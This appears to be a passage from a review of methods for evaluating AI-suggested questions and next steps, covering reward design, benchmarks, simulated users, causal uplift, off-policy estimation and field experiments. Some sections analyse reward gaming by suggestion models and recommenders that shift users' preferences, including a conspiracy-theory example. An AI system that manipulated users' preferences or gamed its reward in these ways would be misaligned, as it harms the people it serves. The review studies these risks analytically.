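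- **Answerability:** a real shopper might ask the question, and the assistant can deal with it. "Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow?" fails.
- **Factuality:** the question fits the real world. "Does the shop sell time machines?" fails.
- **Information gain:** the question refines or extends the shopper's request, for example by adding a brand, a feature or a specific budget.

The system multiplies the three scores:

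*r(s)* = *r*_ans · *r*_fact · *r*_info

A list of *k* suggestions earns the average of their scores, multiplied by a format score that enforces correctly structured output. Suppose a shopper writes "I want to buy a router", the format is valid, and each criterion is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| Suggestion | Answerability | Factuality | Information gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
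| "Do you have a Wi-Fi 6 router under 2,500 pesos?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Can you recommend a router?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Is there a Wi-Fi 6 router for 1 peso?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The list scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Averaging all nine marks instead would give 0.78, and a model could then earn a good reward for fluent questions about products that don't exist. Multiplication prevents strength on one criterion from making up for failure on another.

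Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on lists that had received a click, then used reinforcement learning to raise the quality score. To find harder training cases, they ran the model on conversations in which nobody had clicked, and kept those where the quality of its suggestions varied most. They measured this by the variance of the scores:

*u* = (1/*k*) Σ ( *r(sᵢ)* − average *r* )²

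For the router list, *u* = (0.67² + 0.33² + 0.33²) / 3 ≈ 0.22, the highest possible value for three suggestions that each score 0 or 1. The researchers take a high variance as a sign that the request is ambiguous or that the model handles it poorly. However, the variance is zero when all three suggestions fail, so this method misses conversations where the shopper gets no help.

The researchers tested QualEQS on 500 shoppers' queries from their EQS-Benchmark. Strict accuracy, the share of queries for which every suggestion passed all three criteria, was 86.1% for QualEQS and 36.7% for the untrained Qwen3-4B. The untrained model is a weak baseline, though, and Qwen-flash, a larger commercial model, reached 75.4% without any special training. Choosing cases by variance made only a modest difference. When the researchers trained on all the unclicked conversations instead, strict accuracy was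 81.6%.

Most of the improvement was in answerability, which rose from 62.1% to 94.7%. QualEQS did worst on questions about the shopping platform itself, which often depend on its rules and policies. Across all queries, 90.6% of individual suggestions passed. Given the strict accuracy, this means that lists with any bad suggestions had about two out of three on average. The remaining failures are therefore concentrated in a small group of queries, including some of the kind the variance method tends to miss.

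### How well the two measures were tested

Bing's A/B test of its alternative to clicks still measured clicks, so it shows that people were more willing to click on questions that judges had called useful, but not that the answers helped them. Bing also tracked a success rate for the whole search engine, which rose by 0.05%. A large rise was unlikely because suggestions are a small part of a results page, but the paper doesn't explain how Bing defines success or report whether the change could be due to chance. It also reports no live test of the click-trained model. The case against clicks would be much stronger if that model had attracted more clicks than DeepSuggest despite its less useful suggestions.

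Alibaba judged suggestions by chat volume and sales. QualEQS increased chat interactions by 6.8% and the number of buyers by 6.2% compared with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in addition to the gains in orders and sales described earlier. Chat volume is ambiguous because it rises both when a suggestion starts a helpful exchange and when a shopper has to ask again. The sales figures don't show whether people bought the right router or later returned it.

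Sun and colleagues say that their offline quality scores correlate strongly with online results, which would let a team predict a new product's gains before it has much click data. They base this on three experiment groups, whose online ranking would match their offline ranking by chance one time in six.

The offline scores may also be biased, because one Qwen model supplied the reward during training and a larger Qwen model judged the finished system on the same three criteria. QualEQS may have learned what Qwen models score highly as well as what makes a good suggestion. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 90.4% of 500 suggestions. But if the sample was like QualEQS's own output, where about nine in ten suggestions pass, a judge that approved everything would agree with people about as often.

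The criteria also reflect one company's idea of quality. The judge is told to reject "Are there cheaper phones?" because the budget is vague, although many shoppers would ask that. The researchers removed unclear queries and isolated words from the test set, so the benchmark provides little evidence about shoppers who don't yet know what they want, who arguably need suggestions most.

### Human and model judges

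Liu and colleagues, who also trained their suggestion model partly on a checklist, were more cautious about their evaluation. They used judges from three model families, then declined to treat the judges' scores as fully independent evidence because the same kind of checklist had shaped the training. Their main evidence was clicks and a comparison in which people saw two lists side by side and chose the better one. The measure was:

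(lists judged better − lists judged worse) / all comparisons

Across 150 conversations, the full system scored +0.44 against a prompted model. Removing the checklist from training lowered the human score by 0.09, and removing predicted clicks lowered it by 0.11. Clicks therefore seem to contain some information about quality that the checklist lacks, so a team that has click data should probably use it.

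Model judges can also distort comparisons between assistants. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can make a useful closing offer after the user has signalled that a task is finished. In one conversation, a user has finished preparing for an event and plans to load the car the next day. The reply "Drive safe" fails, while advice to pack in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first, passes because it uses a detail the user mentioned. A language model wrote the marking criteria for each case before the assistant replied, so it could not adjust them to suit the answer.

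GPT-5.5 did best of the 16 models tested, passing 37.2% of these cases, while 14 of the others passed fewer than 20%. In a sample of eight models, nearly all the failures were generic closings or repetitions of work already delivered. Pass rates were only weakly related to scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a stronger model won't necessarily make better offers.

The original judge, GPT-5.4, came from the same company as the winner, GPT-5.5. On a smaller set of conversations, GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points with that judge, 8.2 with a judge from Anthropic, and 5.0 with one from Moonshot. It still won with the other two judges, but most of its lead disappeared.

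Harfi and colleagues also checked whether people want such offers. Raters preferred replies the model wrote after seeing the marking criteria to its ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This suggests that people can welcome a specific closing offer. However, the criteria described what a good offer would look like, and the raters were reading invented conversations. Someone who has just finished a long task may have less patience for another paragraph.

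### Benchmarks of what to ask and when

A good suggestion at the wrong moment can be a nuisance, so some recent benchmarks score timing separately. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, for *ProAgentBench*. A model had to predict from the preceding few minutes of activity whether the person was about to turn to an AI assistant, and what they would ask. The best prompted model was right about the timing 64.4% of the time, and the best result for identifying the type of help was 38.2%.

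Real behaviour is a better basis for such a test than invented behaviour. An eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 741 real examples reached 74.0% on timing, compared with 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic ones. But the benchmark treats the person's own question as the correct answer, so a suggestion that would have saved them an hour scores badly if they didn't think of it. The likely step can differ from the best step here, as it can in back-office work.

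Research on clarifying questions offers a way to avoid this problem. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which they knew exactly which facts were missing. For example, a model might be told only that an animal can swim and have to work out whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model asks whether the animal has gills, a "yes" gives it enough information to answer "shark", but after a "no" it needs to ask more.

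Their main measure, *final sufficiency*, is whether the information the model has gathered leaves only one possible answer. The measure ignores the answer the model gives, so a lucky guess earns no credit. This matters because a model in an earlier medical benchmark answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything. Huang and colleagues found that models usually noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped too early. In medical problems where one finding determines which test comes next, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually collected every fact.

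A similar test could work for suggested questions. The suggestion "Why was my card declined?" would pass if the reply gave the customer one clear next step, and fail if they still had to choose between calling the bank and trying another card. Outside a puzzle, though, someone would have to decide which facts are enough.

A benchmark must also penalise unnecessary questions, or a system could do well by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that were needed, with recall, the share of needed questions that the system asked:

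F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that asks ten questions, including the only two that were needed, has perfect recall but a precision of 20%, so its F1 is 33%. In this benchmark, AI agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it.

A model that gives good answers about what to do may not act on them. *DelegationBench* (2026) compares models' decisions with human labels on when an agent should check with the user before acting. Every model tested chose to check less often when carrying out the task than when only judging what to do. Scores also changed with the wording of the question, and a policy could score well without responding to the differences between scenarios. A team that asks a model "Would this be a good moment for a suggestion?" could run into the same problems.

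### Whether the person finished the task

The most direct alternative to counting clicks is to check whether the person got what they came for. If the suggestion was "Update my card", that could mean checking whether the payment went through, even if the customer ignored the button and used the website instead.

*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) applies this idea to shopping by linking people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Its measure, product follow-through, is the share of answers followed by a visit to the product the assistant named. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to the named product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. After answers that recommended a product, 54% of visits followed a web search and 89% showed no sign of having come from the assistant, so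 counting clicks on the assistant's links would miss most of them.

Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers. A visit is also only a step towards a purchase, and some people may have looked at the product anyway. But the same approach could credit a suggestion that the person acts on later or somewhere else.

Deciding whether a task is complete is hard because automatic checks and people can disagree. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The test checks automatically whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it marked as successes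 were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of this disagreement reflects faults in the automatic check, which can't distinguish a partly completed task from a correct refusal under company policy. Some of it may reflect mistakes by the participants, who saw the conversation but not the database. For example, a customer may be satisfied because they believe the agent issued a refund when it didn't. For the failed payment, it would make sense to record both whether the money arrived and whether the customer thought the problem was solved, and to examine cases where the two differ.

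### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model to play the user. A simulated user can try thousands of suggestions overnight, and its goal is known, so researchers can check whether the assistant reached it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses this method to test assistants that watch a user work in several apps and must infer the user's goal and decide when to step in. The best models completed 42% of its 143 tasks.

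The results depend on how closely the simulation resembles real people. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with human participants on the same 165 tasks. Real customers often wrote very short messages, gave details gradually and complained when something went wrong. The simulators tended to be polite, give every detail at the start and keep cooperating when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulators. The simulators also rated the quality of the conversations too highly. A simulated user this cooperative would probably accept too many suggested questions, which would make adherence look higher than it is.

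*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that switching only the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. With real American users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of the gap between simulated and real results is expected, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in only five simulated runs, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

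The average gap between simulated and real success was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with the first group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. A team that tested only with simulated users could miss this difference.

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, the correlation between their ratings and human ratings was about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Such simulators can weed out clearly worse assistants but are less reliable for choosing between two of similar quality. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many systems with simulators, then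 having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

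## How can the effect of a suggestion on behaviour be measured?

Even if a person follows a suggestion and finishes the task, the suggestion may have made no difference, because they might have finished without it. The counterfactual is what the person would have done, or achieved, had they not seen the suggestion. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls the difference between the two outcomes *uplift*:

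uplift = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Here *Y*(1) is the outcome with the recommendation and *Y*(0) is the outcome without it. Only one of the two happens to a given person, so nobody can observe one person's uplift. Researchers can estimate only the average uplift, which they do by comparing groups.

Suggestions also change the behaviour that developers use to score them. If an assistant predicts that customers will update their card and shows them a button for it, some will update it because of the button, and the prediction will look correct in the log. An assistant can also score well without changing behaviour, by suggesting what people were about to type. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* gives the example of bottled water, which a traditional recommender suggests to likely buyers, many of whom would have bought it anyway.

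### Clickers, non-clickers and everyone else

Suppose a company shows a suggestion to 1,000 randomly chosen customers with a failed payment and shows nothing to another 1,000. It then counts how many in each group solve their problem.

| Group | People | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion and clicked | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Saw the suggestion and didn't click | 700 | 380 | 54% |
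| Everyone who saw the suggestion | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| Everyone who didn't see it | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Customers who clicked the suggestion had a success rate about 26 percentage points higher than those who didn't, but showing the suggestion raised the success rate by only 2 points. The 26-point gap is a misleading measure of the suggestion's effect because customers choose whether to click, and those who do may be more determined or have a simpler problem.

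If the suggestion works only through clicks, all 20 extra successes were among the 300 clickers, so it raised their success rate by about 6.7 points (2 / 0.30). Without it, 220 of them, or 73%, would have solved the problem anyway. So about 19 of the 26 points are due to who clicked, and fewer than 7 are due to the suggestion. Crediting the suggestion with all 240 successes among clickers would overstate its effect by a factor of 12.

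The assumption about clicks may be wrong, because some customers may read "Update my card", remember where the card settings are and go there without clicking. If 10 of the non-clickers succeeded this way, the gain among clickers would be only 3.3 points. If the suggestion instead distracted 10 non-clickers who would otherwise have succeeded, the gain among clickers would be 10 points. The overall effect is 2 points in both cases, so it is the safer number to report.

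A real test with 1,000 people in each group couldn't establish even that, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6 points. The suggestion might have done nothing or slightly reduced success. The company would need roughly 9,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Collecting more clicks wouldn't fix the 26-point comparison, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

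The gap between how often people click on recommendations and how much recommendations change their behaviour can be just as large in practice. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) studied the browsing of 2.1 million Amazon users over nine months. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations. But someone who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves might have searched for hats anyway.

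To separate the two cases, Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped, for example after a television appearance, while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Suppose 900 extra people visit the gloves and the hat gets only 9 extra clicks. The recommendation then causes about 1% of visitors to view the hat, even if 5% normally click on it. Using more than 4,000 such products, they estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. The estimate covers page views, not purchases, and products that suddenly become popular may be unusual. However, they also cite a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site in which recommendations raised page views per user by only 5–9%.

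### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Experiments take time and users, so teams often try to estimate from existing logs how well a new policy would work. The difficulty is that a log contains outcomes only for the suggestions the old policy chose to show. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes the standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to outcomes of suggestions that the old policy rarely showed. To evaluate a new policy *π* from a log that the old policy *π*₀ produced, the formula is:

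*V̂(π)* = (1/*n*) Σ *rᵢ* · *π(aᵢ | sᵢ)* / *π*₀*(aᵢ | sᵢ)*

For each of the *n* logged cases, *sᵢ* is the situation, *aᵢ* is the suggestion the person saw and *rᵢ* is the result. The fraction is the weight, which is the new policy's probability of showing that suggestion in that situation divided by the old policy's probability.

Suppose the old policy randomly showed "Why was my card declined?" 80% of the time and "Update my card" 20% of the time. The company wants to know what would happen if it swapped the two percentages.

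| Suggestion | Times shown | Solved | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why was my card declined?" | 800 | 400 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| "Update my card" | 200 | 140 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |

The company can estimate, without showing the new policy to anyone, that its success rate would be (400 × 0.25 + 140 × 4) / 1,000 = 66%, compared with 54% for the old one.

The method works only if the old policy chose suggestions with enough randomness. If it showed "Update my card" only to customers who had mistyped a digit, the log contains no evidence of how the button would work for anyone else. Similarly, a log can't be used to test whether a suggestion is better than none unless the old policy sometimes showed nothing at random. Many systems always show something, so their logs can at best be used to compare suggestions with each other.

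A different problem is that rare suggestions can produce impossible estimates. If the old policy showed a suggestion once in every 1,000 cases and the new one would always show it, each logged case where it was shown gets a weight of 1,000. A single success in a log of 500 cases would then give an estimated success rate of 200%. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an advertising example with about a million items in which the estimated click-through rate is also far above 100%. The formula is right on average over many hypothetical logs, but the estimate from a company's single log can be far off.

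When a language model writes suggestions freely, almost every exact wording is rare. The probability of a question is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each of 12 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the model writes that exact question about once in 4,000 attempts. Small differences between two models also multiply. If the new model is 1.5 times as likely to choose each of the 12 tokens, the weight for the whole question is about 130. Most of the questions the new model would write won't be in the old log. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) points out that many companies can't calculate the weights, because they rent models that don't provide token probabilities.

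In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether the method improved when they adjusted the weights so that a few cases no longer dominated the estimate. They used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. The adjusted data passed the usual diagnostic, but the method picked the better of two versions only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The old version had rarely written the kinds of answer that the new versions typically wrote, and reweighting cannot supply missing data. Landesberg and Narayan think the method may still work for short outputs, near-identical models or a choice among tools. That would include a fixed menu of buttons, and perhaps some very short suggested questions.

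One way to make the gaps in the log smaller is to pool texts that mean nearly the same thing. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) applies the weights to groups of similar sentences, and Xiang and colleagues give old responses more weight when they are close in meaning to the new model's. Both methods assume that people respond similarly to similar wording. At ByteDance, replacing "specific" with "concrete" in one suggestion nearly halved its predicted appeal, so the assumption may be risky for text this short.

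Another approach is to have the new model write fresh suggestions and predict how people would respond. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, checks such predictions against real experiments. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours. They scored each new version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed conversations, then converted the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the predictions identified significant changes with an F1 of 81.1%, and none were in the wrong direction. Without this conversion, the classifier's scores had an F1 of 34.3% and were in the wrong direction 31 times.

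This is good evidence that a team can decide offline which versions to test first, but Li and colleagues still use randomised experiments to decide what to launch. Their target is also engagement, which, like chat volume, can rise when an answer fails.

Logs can still make a small experiment more precise. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers logs in which the choice of model is correlated with other influences on the outcome. It uses a small randomised experiment, which allows a fair comparison, to learn how text relates to real outcomes, then uses the much larger log to reduce random error.

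### Models that learn from their own influence

A suggestion also affects the data from which later models learn. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the cycle: a company deploys a model, the model changes people's behaviour, and the company retrains the model on that behaviour. In an invented example, customers with a failed payment respond to two buttons as follows:

| Button shown | Ask for a person | Update their card |
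|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 28% |
| "Talk to a person" | 40% | 28% |
| "Update my card" | 30% | 48% |

A model trained before there were any buttons learns that customers most often ask for a person, so it suggests that. In the new log, 40% of customers ask for a person and 28% update their card. When the company retrains the model, the lead for asking for a person has grown from 2 points to 12, and the model looks more accurate than before. The company cannot tell from the new log that 48% would have chosen "Update my card" if the model had suggested it instead.

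*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, provides the standard mathematics for predictions that change what they predict. Let *θ* be the model's settings (not adherence, as before), *D(θ)* the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and *ℓ(z; θ)* its error on a case *z*. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it helps to create:

*PR(θ)* = E[ *ℓ(z; θ)* ], with *z* drawn from *D(θ)*

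A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A *performatively stable* model only has to be the best predictor of the data it produces. In the table, "Talk to a person" is stable because a team that looks only at the resulting log would choose it again. It isn't optimal, because "Update my card" would be right 48% of the time instead of 40%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, so repeated retraining may settle on a poor suggestion.

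Even the optimal model is only the best at predicting what customers will do. If the "Talk to a person" button persuaded 60% of customers to join the queue, it would be the most accurate suggestion, even if most of them only needed to correct a digit. A system judged on prediction therefore scores higher when its suggestions make people more predictable. Developers can limit this problem by regularly showing no button to a small random group and recording what those customers do. This keeps the first row of the table up to date, and the company can train the model on outcomes instead of on which step was most common.

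### When the suggestion changes what people want

So far, the customer's goal has stayed the same. But suppose someone likes writing their own emails, and their assistant offers a draft every time. After six months, they prefer the drafts and find writing tedious. The suggestions did harm if judged by the person's original preferences, but helped if judged by the new ones.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences before it goes live. Carroll and colleagues train a model on users' past choices to infer how their preferences change after they see different recommendations. They then simulate the same users with a new recommender and compare the changes with "safe" shifts, such as those expected under random recommendations. In their tests, a recommender trained for long-term engagement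 pushed users towards a single kind of content, and one trained for immediate engagement did so less strongly. Penalising departures from the safe shifts reduced the effect while still producing engagement. However, the users were simulated and the method assumes that researchers know how choices reflect preferences, so these tests don't show how often real systems have this effect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences a system should serve once it can change them. They extend the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he is shown scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because he now likes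 them. The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions at each moment will turn him into a believer.

They compare eight possible answers:

| Whose preferences count | Argument for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Hindsight is often better informed | Excuses any influence that leaves them content |
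| The person's at the start | Later changes seem to earn the system nothing | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | Leaves room for natural change | Gives no credit for helping them improve on it |
| Those at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Rules out influence | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Those at each moment, ignoring all later effects | The system can't plan to change people | Can still favour clickbait, and is less capable |
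| One set chosen as correct | Gives a clear standard | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person must do at least as well as without the system | No version is worse off | May allow only doing nothing |

Using the person's original preferences can also go badly, even if it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. If the system used his final preferences instead, it could satisfy almost any standard by persuading him to accept the result. Carroll and colleagues note that common methods of training chatbots resemble this, because people rate answers after reading them.

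The last answer in the table is a sensible test for most everyday suggestions. Correcting a mistyped digit passes easily, because every version of the customer wants the payment to go through. The versions disagree about suggestions that alter habits, skills or opinions, and often nothing passes the test in those cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Measurement can inform those judgements, because the paper defines influence as a difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Comparing users who get suggestions with a randomly chosen group who don't can show that difference on average, but not whether it is an improvement.

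### Randomly withholding suggestions

A company can measure the effect of a suggestion directly by having the system prepare one for every user and then randomly hiding some of the suggestions. Most of the live tests of suggestions are designed differently. ByteDance and Bing, for example, compared a new system with an older one, so their results can't show whether users would have been just as well off with no suggestions.

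The choice of measure can also rule out that comparison. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) reports a 15-day test at the video app Kuaishou, in which a new system for completing users' searches raised click-through rate by 4.08% over the existing system and the rate at which people used the feature again the next day by 0.646%. Neither measure can be calculated for people who never see the feature, so an experiment that withholds it from one group needs an outcome that both groups can achieve, such as a completed payment.

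*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a good model for such an experiment, although it tested withholding AI-written summaries of search results instead of suggestions. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. Over 95% of each group noticed no change or weren't sure.

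The extension also recorded when Google would have shown a summary, which was in only about 42% of searches. Including the other searches dilutes the measured effect. Across all searches, people clicked through to 0.52 outside websites per search with summaries left on and 0.64 with them hidden. Among only the searches that would have had a summary, the figures were 0.38 and 0.61, a difference about twice as large. The other searches served as a check, since they had no summary to hide, and clicks there were nearly the same in both groups.

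Hiding the summaries had a large effect on clicks but made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google or how easily they thought they found information. A team that tracked only one of these measures would therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose. The satisfaction result is weaker than it looks because people can't say whether they miss a feature if they haven't noticed it is gone. The survey also didn't measure whether participants found correct answers.

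A third group had to use Google's AI Mode for every search. Many of its members uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable if one kind of person leaves one group more often than the others.

An experiment can also randomise each occasion instead of each person, so that the same person sometimes gets a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* describes a six-week trial called HeartSteps, in which an app randomly sent people suggestions to be active, up to five times a day. On average, a suggestion raised step count by 24% compared with no suggestion, but the effect was mainly at the beginning of the trial.

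This design needs fewer people because it compares each person partly with themselves. It suits suggestions with immediate, short-lived effects, but it can miss what people learn. Someone who saw "Update my card" on Monday may remember the card settings on Thursday, when the app shows no suggestion. The suggestion then helps on both days, so the comparison underestimates its effect. Randomising by person avoids this but requires a larger experiment.

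### Long-term holdout groups

The fading effect in HeartSteps shows why a short test can mislead. A company can instead run a long-term holdout, withholding a feature from a small random group for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities on when this is worthwhile. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely switches between good and bad over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results. The size of an effect changes more often. Pinterest's notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the increase later fell to 2.5%.

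The exceptions they list are similar to suggestions. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. In another Facebook experiment, a random group saw posts ranked with fewer penalties for low quality, including for clickbait. They were more active after one month but less active after two years. If suggestions behave like notifications or clickbait, a one-week test such as ByteDance's could favour a system that eventually drives people away.

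The product keeps changing during a holdout experiment, so after a year the result reflects a series of different suggestion systems and can't show which one helped. A small holdout group may also fail to reveal a 2-point effect. *SQR* (2018) recommends running a holdout only when a team has a strong reason to believe that people will respond differently over time. Suggestions seem to meet that condition, since people may gradually learn what an assistant can do or start ignoring its buttons. But a holdout should track more than daily use, which measures engagement rather than benefit.

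### After the session, and without the suggestions

Some payments go through only after the chat has ended, so the result depends on how long the company follows both groups. Suppose 62% of customers with the suggestion and 60% without it have paid after a day, but 85% of both groups have paid after a week. The suggestion led some customers to pay sooner but produced no extra payments by the end of the week. The company would need both measurements to see this. Later outcomes are usually closer to what people care about, but more things influence them, so small effects are harder to detect.

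Following up still doesn't show whether people have learned anything or merely become dependent on the suggestions. To find out, researchers can randomly give one group help during practice and then test everyone without it. Nachez's *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* reports three such trials with 1,222 participants. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 57% of problems, compared with 73% for those who hadn't, and gave up nearly twice as often.

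The first trial screened participants in a flawed way that is easy to repeat. According to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, the researchers removed participants who did badly during practice, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept more weak participants, which would have lowered its later scores even if the AI did no harm. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before practice, and the AI group still did worse.

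The AI in these trials could supply whole answers, so the result may not apply to an assistant that only suggests what to ask. Participants weren't penalized for wrong answers, and their pay didn't depend on performance, so some may have skipped problems they would have attempted at work. A test without suggestions matters much more for a student or trainee than for a customer who will always have suggestions available.

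Some of the drop could also be a reaction to suddenly losing the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) uses a design that can help separate this reaction from a lasting loss. Undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then take tests without it immediately and a week later. If the AI group does worse only on the first test, the loss was probably temporary, but if the gap is still there a week later, those students probably learned less.

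## Do people work better with suggested steps, and when do they follow wrong ones?

People often work faster with suggested steps, and beginners usually gain the most. People also follow many wrong suggestions, especially when they skip a check they could have made.

### Suggested replies on a support desk

The best evidence of a benefit comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the US.

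The company bought a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool read each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to conversations handled by the best agents. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them. When the tool had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

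Agents needed a three-hour training session before using the tool, and only two people ran these sessions. Members of the same team therefore started at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after the agent got the tool with how work changed over the same months among agents who didn't have it.

This is weaker than random assignment because managers chose which agents got the tool first. Agents who got the tool were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Adjusting for differences between agents and for their growing experience reduced the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group and had to use other agents for comparison.

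The 15% gain is in problems solved per hour, and most of it came from speed. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at the same time. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gains differed widely between agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear gain. New agents also improved faster, and after two months with the tool they did as well as agents who had worked without it for more than six months. These results make sense if the tool mainly passes on the habits of the best agents, who have little to learn from their own methods.

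The best agents even solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may distract these agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. An experiment at Alibaba points to another explanation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some support agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Service became faster and better overall, and weaker agents gained the most, but top agents performed worse. Ni and colleagues link this decline to multitasking. If they are right, limiting the number of chats an agent handles at once might help more than improving the suggestions.

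The pattern also holds for simpler suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of software that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find customers. The software cut the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and the least experienced drivers benefited most.

### Adherence and learning

The support agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they saw. Productivity rose by 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month, and by almost 25% among the fifth who followed the most. This doesn't prove that following more suggestions causes a larger gain, because the agents who followed more may have had work that suited the tool better.

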